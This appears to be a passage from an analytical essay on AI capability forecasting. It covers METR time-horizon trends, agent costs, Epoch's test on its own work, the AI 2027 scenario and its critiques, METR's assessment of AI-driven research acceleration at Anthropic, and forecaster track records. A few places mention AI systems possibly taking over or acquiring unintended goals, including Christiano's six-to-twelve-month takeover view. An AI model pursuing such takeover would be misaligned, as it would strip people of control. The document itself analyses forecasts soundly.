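METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), covered 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, to about an hour for the best model of March 2025. That is an 1,800-fold increase, or 10.8 doublings in 73 months.

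In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test suite and removed flawed ones. It did not run the oldest models on the new suite, so METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but recent models had improved much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new data, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The two doubling times describe the same graph but are measured from different starting dates.

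By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR labelled all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

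METR responded with a harder suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A METR employee calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the seven-month doubling trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

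In METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers. If the speed-up was a one-off, the doubling time may now stay near 3.6 months. If AI research is itself speeding up, as METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests (discussed in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), the doubling time should keep falling.

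### Extrapolating to a month of work

An increase in task length from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is log₂(27) ≈ 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 2.6 doublings. If each took 3.6 months, a model would be able to finish tasks of that length about nine and a half months after METR's report, in September 2027.

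The table shows how much the date changes under other assumptions. The last column assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio in METR's first paper, so it starts from 5.4 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50% success | One-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4.2 months | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | October 2029 |

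The one-hour and 27-hour figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different task suites. Changing the suite can substantially change the same model's score. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4, a difference of more than one doubling.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve than METR's. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing that range, therefore required less improvement than it seemed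 to. This objection does not apply to the growth since March 2025, which began at an hour.

The pace could also slow because companies can't keep increasing the share of their computing power that they use for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share was sizeable, since a company can raise it from 1% to 50% only once. METR's November figures did not show the slowdown, though the forecast period has another year left. METR replies to people who expect an S-curve that its data show no sign of levelling off, and that fitting a curve to only the early part of an S gives wildly different ceilings. The second point is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out.

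### Success half the time

One objection to the 50% horizon is that few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of their tasks. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. In the worked example above, the curve would put the 99% horizon at about 35 seconds. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

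If that is right, demanding more reliability delays the arrival of a given ability without preventing it. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at the current pace. But the gap is not always fivefold. In February 2026 METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a gap of nearly fourteenfold. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements the following month.)

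How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. Even then, the user has to recognise the failure, which is easy when a program doesn't run but much harder when a legal opinion is wrong.

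### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Most jobs are not like this, as METR acknowledges. In 2025 it found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and it later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *How to game the METR plot* adds that AI companies deliberately train models on the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that METR uses. When the post appeared, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon noticeably.

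The larger suite weakens the complaint about the number of tasks, but doesn't resolve the one about training. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the abilities METR measures most easily are also the ones companies improve most easily.

METR replies that horizons in other domains have followed similar exponential trends from different starting points. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field where AI's horizon is a hundredth as long as in software would be two years behind, or almost four if they double every seven months. An exponentialist can therefore accept that AI is weak at most jobs today and still expect it to do them soon. The argument fails if AI improves much more slowly at work that is hard to check, and there is much less data on that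 kind of work.

The November report included some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR found improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too, which must be true for the exponential view to hold, but it found no doubling time for them comparable to the one for software. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short, and said much more work was needed.

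Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work. One extrapolation implied that on 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which work out to about 12 and 9 minutes respectively.

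Most of the fault there lies with the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, not from a METR measurement. METR's figure of 27 hours looks similar but is a 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it is 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet on messy work. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible or badly described, AI cannot reach 80% at any task length.

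At a success rate near 50%, the gap is smaller but still large. OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. If AI improves as fast at real work as it does on the benchmark, closing that gap would take just over three doublings, or one year at METR's pace. Naam argues that AI has been improving far more slowly at real work.

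### The people behind the human times

A horizon is only as accurate as the human times behind it, and METR often has just a few attempts at a task. It also averages only the successful ones. If two people finish in 5 hours and a third gives up after 12, the task counts as 5 hours long. Leaving out failed attempts makes the times shorter, but METR believes they are still too long overall, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

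In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

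This result supports the exponential view more than it may seem to. If all of METR's human times were wrong by the same factor, the line on the graph would shift up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the projected date for AI to finish month-long tasks by a little over four months at the current pace.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest contractors took on the hardest tasks, and asked METR for the data. If the strongest contractors did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. METR can also afford the fewest human attempts at long tasks, since one attempt at a month-long task costs a month of an expert's pay.

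### What a long task costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether longer horizons were simply the result of spending more money. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the time the task takes a person, which gives an hourly rate to compare with a human wage. If horizons and the cost of running the agent both triple each year, AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster, the graph shows progress that is too expensive for employers to use.

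Ord found that a model's hourly cost rose steeply near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, which is more than a human engineer costs. One attempt at such a task would cost $525, and since half the attempts fail, each success would cost $1,050. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

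A LessWrong reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, disputes this with three findings:

- The cost of AI relative to a person, measured at each model's 50% horizon, has not risen from one leading model to the next.
- Among the tasks that models complete, long ones cost no more per human hour than short ones.
- Horizons still double about every three months if each attempt may cost no more than 1/32 of what a person would.

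The second finding is weak because it leaves out the expensive failures that worried Ord. The third is much stronger because a spending cap turns an expensive success into a failure. If spending were driving the trend, a tight cap should have flattened it.

AI prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with o3. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary widely by benchmark. *The Price of Progress*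 (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

These findings are compatible with Ord's because Ord looked at the cost of the hardest task a new model can do, while Roodman and Bye tracked the cost of an existing ability over time. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to $27 after one year and about $2 after two. High costs at the frontier would then delay the use of AI by a year or two, which matters for forecasts of sudden change but hardly affects a ten-year forecast like Acemoglu's.

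That calculation assumes that agents' work gets cheaper as fast as exam answers do. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article doubted this because real work also involves retries, checking and a person to sign off on the result, and these costs fall more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' subsidies may account for part of the fall in price.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

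Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in jobs directly, by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tested AI on his tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of its employees. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

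Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The scores support the effective altruists' view, while the verdict supports the economists' critique. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best score rose 17 points in about six weeks, which is very fast. But an article that meets 82% of the requirements still needs an employee to find and fix its faults, and finding them can take as long as writing the article. The unmet 18% therefore limits how much labour AI saves. To measure that saving, an economist has to subtract the time spent on repairs, which neither an average score nor a time horizon includes.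 A later section on workplace studies covers METR's trial with software developers, which measured working time directly.

Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and research on AI isn't typical office work. Even so, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra finished 17 points apart on these real tasks, a difference that benchmarks did not show. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index. On research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so Epoch could not have relied on the same models to do the checking.

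## AI 2027 and other capability forecasts, checked against what happened

METR's graph stops at the present, so predicting when AI will take over the work of AI researchers requires extending the trend. The best-known attempt is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes step by step how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, foresaw export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs in a similar scenario he wrote in 2021. Another author, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

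The year 2027 was the one the authors thought most likely, though readers often take it for their central estimate. Their medians were somewhat later, because a delay can be much longer than an early arrival. If something might take anywhere from two years to thirty, the most likely single year can come well before the date by which it has an even chance of having happened. The whole story is also less likely than its date, since it combines many guesses. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the chance that one of these guesses, about the goals the AI systems end up with, is right at perhaps 10% or 20%.

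### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. By the end of that year, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its next model, Agent-1, needs 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating the company's coding to superintelligence.

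The forecast now divides this path into milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next milestone is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each stage should bring the next one closer, because better AI can do more of the work of improving AI. Coding comes first because it is easier to automate than "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running.

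Whether this loop explodes or fizzles out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let I be all the research input so far, and let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. If each doubling of I brings r doublings of S, then S is proportional to I^r. Once AI does all the research, new input arrives at a rate proportional to S, so

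dI/dt ∝ I^r, and the time needed to double I ∝ I^(1 − r).

An intelligence explosion requires r > 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If r is 1.2, each doubling of input takes 13% less time than the one before, so in theory infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress slows. Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find amounts to a claim that r is low or will fall.

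Research also takes computing power for experiments, which makes the condition stricter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula that gives labour and experiments equal weight. Doubling the AI labour with the same chips then raises research input only by a factor of √2, so r has to exceed 2. The condition is less strict if better software also makes experiments need less computing power, or if the company keeps buying chips. People who agree about how clever AI will be can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion will follow.

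### The curve behind the date

AI 2027 supported its date with a model of about 300 lines of code. One version extended METR's trend from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for AI to do an AI company's coding faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Lifland estimated that this would require a horizon of ten years of work, while a fellow forecaster estimated a month and a half. The model gave considerable weight to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

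*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, shows that the curve reaches infinity after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts and however far it has to go. Even if AI began with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user ran the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

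The data had little effect on this curve's forecast. With 2,000 hours in a working year, going from 15-minute tasks to ten-year tasks takes 16.3 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15-nanosecond tasks takes 52 doublings, or just under 45 months. Making today's AI 60 billion times worse therefore delays the result by eight months. On an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years.

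So the 10% largely determined the answer, and titotal complained that the authors had neither explained the number nor allowed for any uncertainty in it. Lifland allowed for uncertainty in it in a revised version. One reason the authors gave for expecting ever-faster doubling was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. This is evidence against ever-faster doubling, because a shrinking delay makes progress between releases look faster than it is. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

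In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project conceded several mistakes. Fixing a bug that titotal had found moved the model's median date for superhuman coders by nine months. Correcting all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, along with some smaller improvements, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings and cut the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

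The group kept its faster-than-exponential curve and said it should have given that curve more weight than the original 45%. METR defines a task's length by how long people take, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. The group also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal doubted that this kind of reasoning carries over to AI, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

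The argument from infinity is a good reason to expect the doubling time to shrink eventually if AI is going to surpass people at everything. But the date depends on when the shrinking begins and how fast it goes, and the argument doesn't establish either. Results since then have been closer to the plain exponential. Counting from April 2025, and ignoring any speed-up in research, titotal's version of the curve gives an 80% horizon of about nine hours by November 2026, while a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives just under five. METR's November result implies roughly 5.4 hours, assuming the usual fivefold gap.

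The two sides also disagree about how people should use such models. titotal argues against basing life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a good fit to past data, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project responds that people still have to make decisions, such as whether to spend three years at law school, and that ignoring when AGI might arrive amounts to betting that it is far off. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies a forecast to the nearest year.

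### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, with 100% meaning on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in a note added in July, when more data had come in.

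They converted the pace into dates. In the scenario, automated coding arrives 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after 33. At 65% of that pace, the two milestones would come after 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would come after 28 and 44 months, in August 2027 and December 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and in February they estimated a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for this.

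The average covers some very different results. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of in June, as predicted. The authors believed, though they were very unsure, that no company had yet trained a model with much more computation than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

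Authors who grade their own forecast choose the categories and the weights. Here they chose the harsher method, which gave 65% in February, while averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. A bigger problem is that the average includes revenue and data centres, neither of which shows that the loop is working. The most important quantity for the loop is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors said this was behind their forecast.

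### How their dates moved

In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates than the original. It then moved them earlier three times in 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
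| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mostly from METR's data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change is a judgement about the capability required, which METR's measurements of the trend cannot settle.

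For this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method in August that doesn't use time horizons. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mark an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

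The estimate of today's uplift is the weakest part of this calculation. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, while a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The calculation gives September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2. Staff surveys like Anthropic's are also unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

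In August the authors also estimated that actual progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Such a wide range honestly reflects that uncertainty, but hardly anything that happens in the next few years could prove it wrong.

Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Bouchard had warned effective altruists against pushing their dates back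 every year. This group pushed its dates back once and then brought them forward, so that criticism fails. But its dates moved by a year or more within three months, so they cannot be accurate to within a year.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November revision was a report by METR. A small METR team had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

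The public part of the case for acceleration rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. The unreleased models in the data were important because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

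Until then, much of the evidence about the research loop had come from the companies' own staff. METR provided an outside estimate of whether the loop had begun, which suggested that AI was already contributing a great deal. Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, close to the result of taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. That estimate put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the same measure that had been behind in February. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

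Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why doubling progress would take far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

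Cotra's formula gives labour and experiments equal weight in software research, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two figures are close but only weakly confirm each other, because Cotra's could be substantially higher or lower and the staff's is the same kind of self-report that METR distrusted in May. Cotra calls the findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

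Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other AI developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR said the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that finding on trust, though it is the most important one for judging whether AI-assisted AI research will lead to explosive progress.

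The published estimates are also less certain than "twice as fast" suggests, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and on many of the benchmarks they are close to the maximum. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

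Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). Either the companies differ or they are measuring different things, and Google has not yet had the kind of outside examination that Anthropic had.

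Even if METR is right about Anthropic, a doubled pace does not show that r is greater than 1. A company that moves from one steady pace to another twice as fast has gained a great deal from AI, but the gains are not yet compounding. To see an explosion under way, METR would have to measure the pace again and find that AI had raised it further. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

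Many people moved their forecasts anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because these forecasters were all reacting to one report, their revisions should not count as independent evidence. Most of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they should not count as independent either, because several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself.

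### Todd's scoring of the forecasters

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, so he was judging a dispute in which he had taken a side. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public who predict AI's progress and effects. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

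| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
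| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have made good forecasts. Of Todd's own five forecasts for the panel, three outcomes fell within his stated ranges and two came much sooner than he expected.

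Part of the error came from not knowing which trend to extend, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often split the difference between the old rate and the new one, and the fast rate continued. Revenue growth sped up for a different reason. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

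Todd's membership of one camp matters more for his choice of what to count than for the numbers, which anyone can look up. His list leans towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put it at around twenty times as long. If the list had covered legal or managerial tasks instead, the forecasters might have underestimated progress by much less.

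Todd includes his one forecast that may turn out too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026. He also reports that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. That is a success for the forecasters, though the economists expected it too.

### Errors in the other direction

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong, even for software. Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude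 Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so even this missed forecast is consistent with Todd's rule for translating optimists.

Anthropic's larger prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, tried to make it precise enough to test, and argued that it was unlikely to come true. METR's findings have since made the prediction look less far-fetched, but no public model yet fits the description of "powerful AI".

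Older forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* compared the computation needed to train an AI with estimates of the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. Its median estimate for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. Events have not refuted either date, since the economy has not been transformed, but she now writes about superintelligence within a year as a real possibility. She made the 2020 estimate while working at effective altruism's largest funder, so effective altruists have also been too cautious.

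Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

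Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and the researchers in the survey build AI, so these errors do not count against economists. Most of the economists in this dispute forecast economic output, and none of these results can test those forecasts. Acemoglu did make a forecast about capability. He wrote in 2024 that large-scale scientific advances from AI did not seem likely within ten years, but in mathematics, at least, they took about two.

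## Why economists who expect strong AI still forecast ordinary growth

Many economists already expect AI to become very capable, so faster progress does not by itself refute their growth forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists put the probability of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61% on average. Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, barely faster than the 2.4% it averaged from 2021 to 2025. The median forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5% when economists assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

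### The survey

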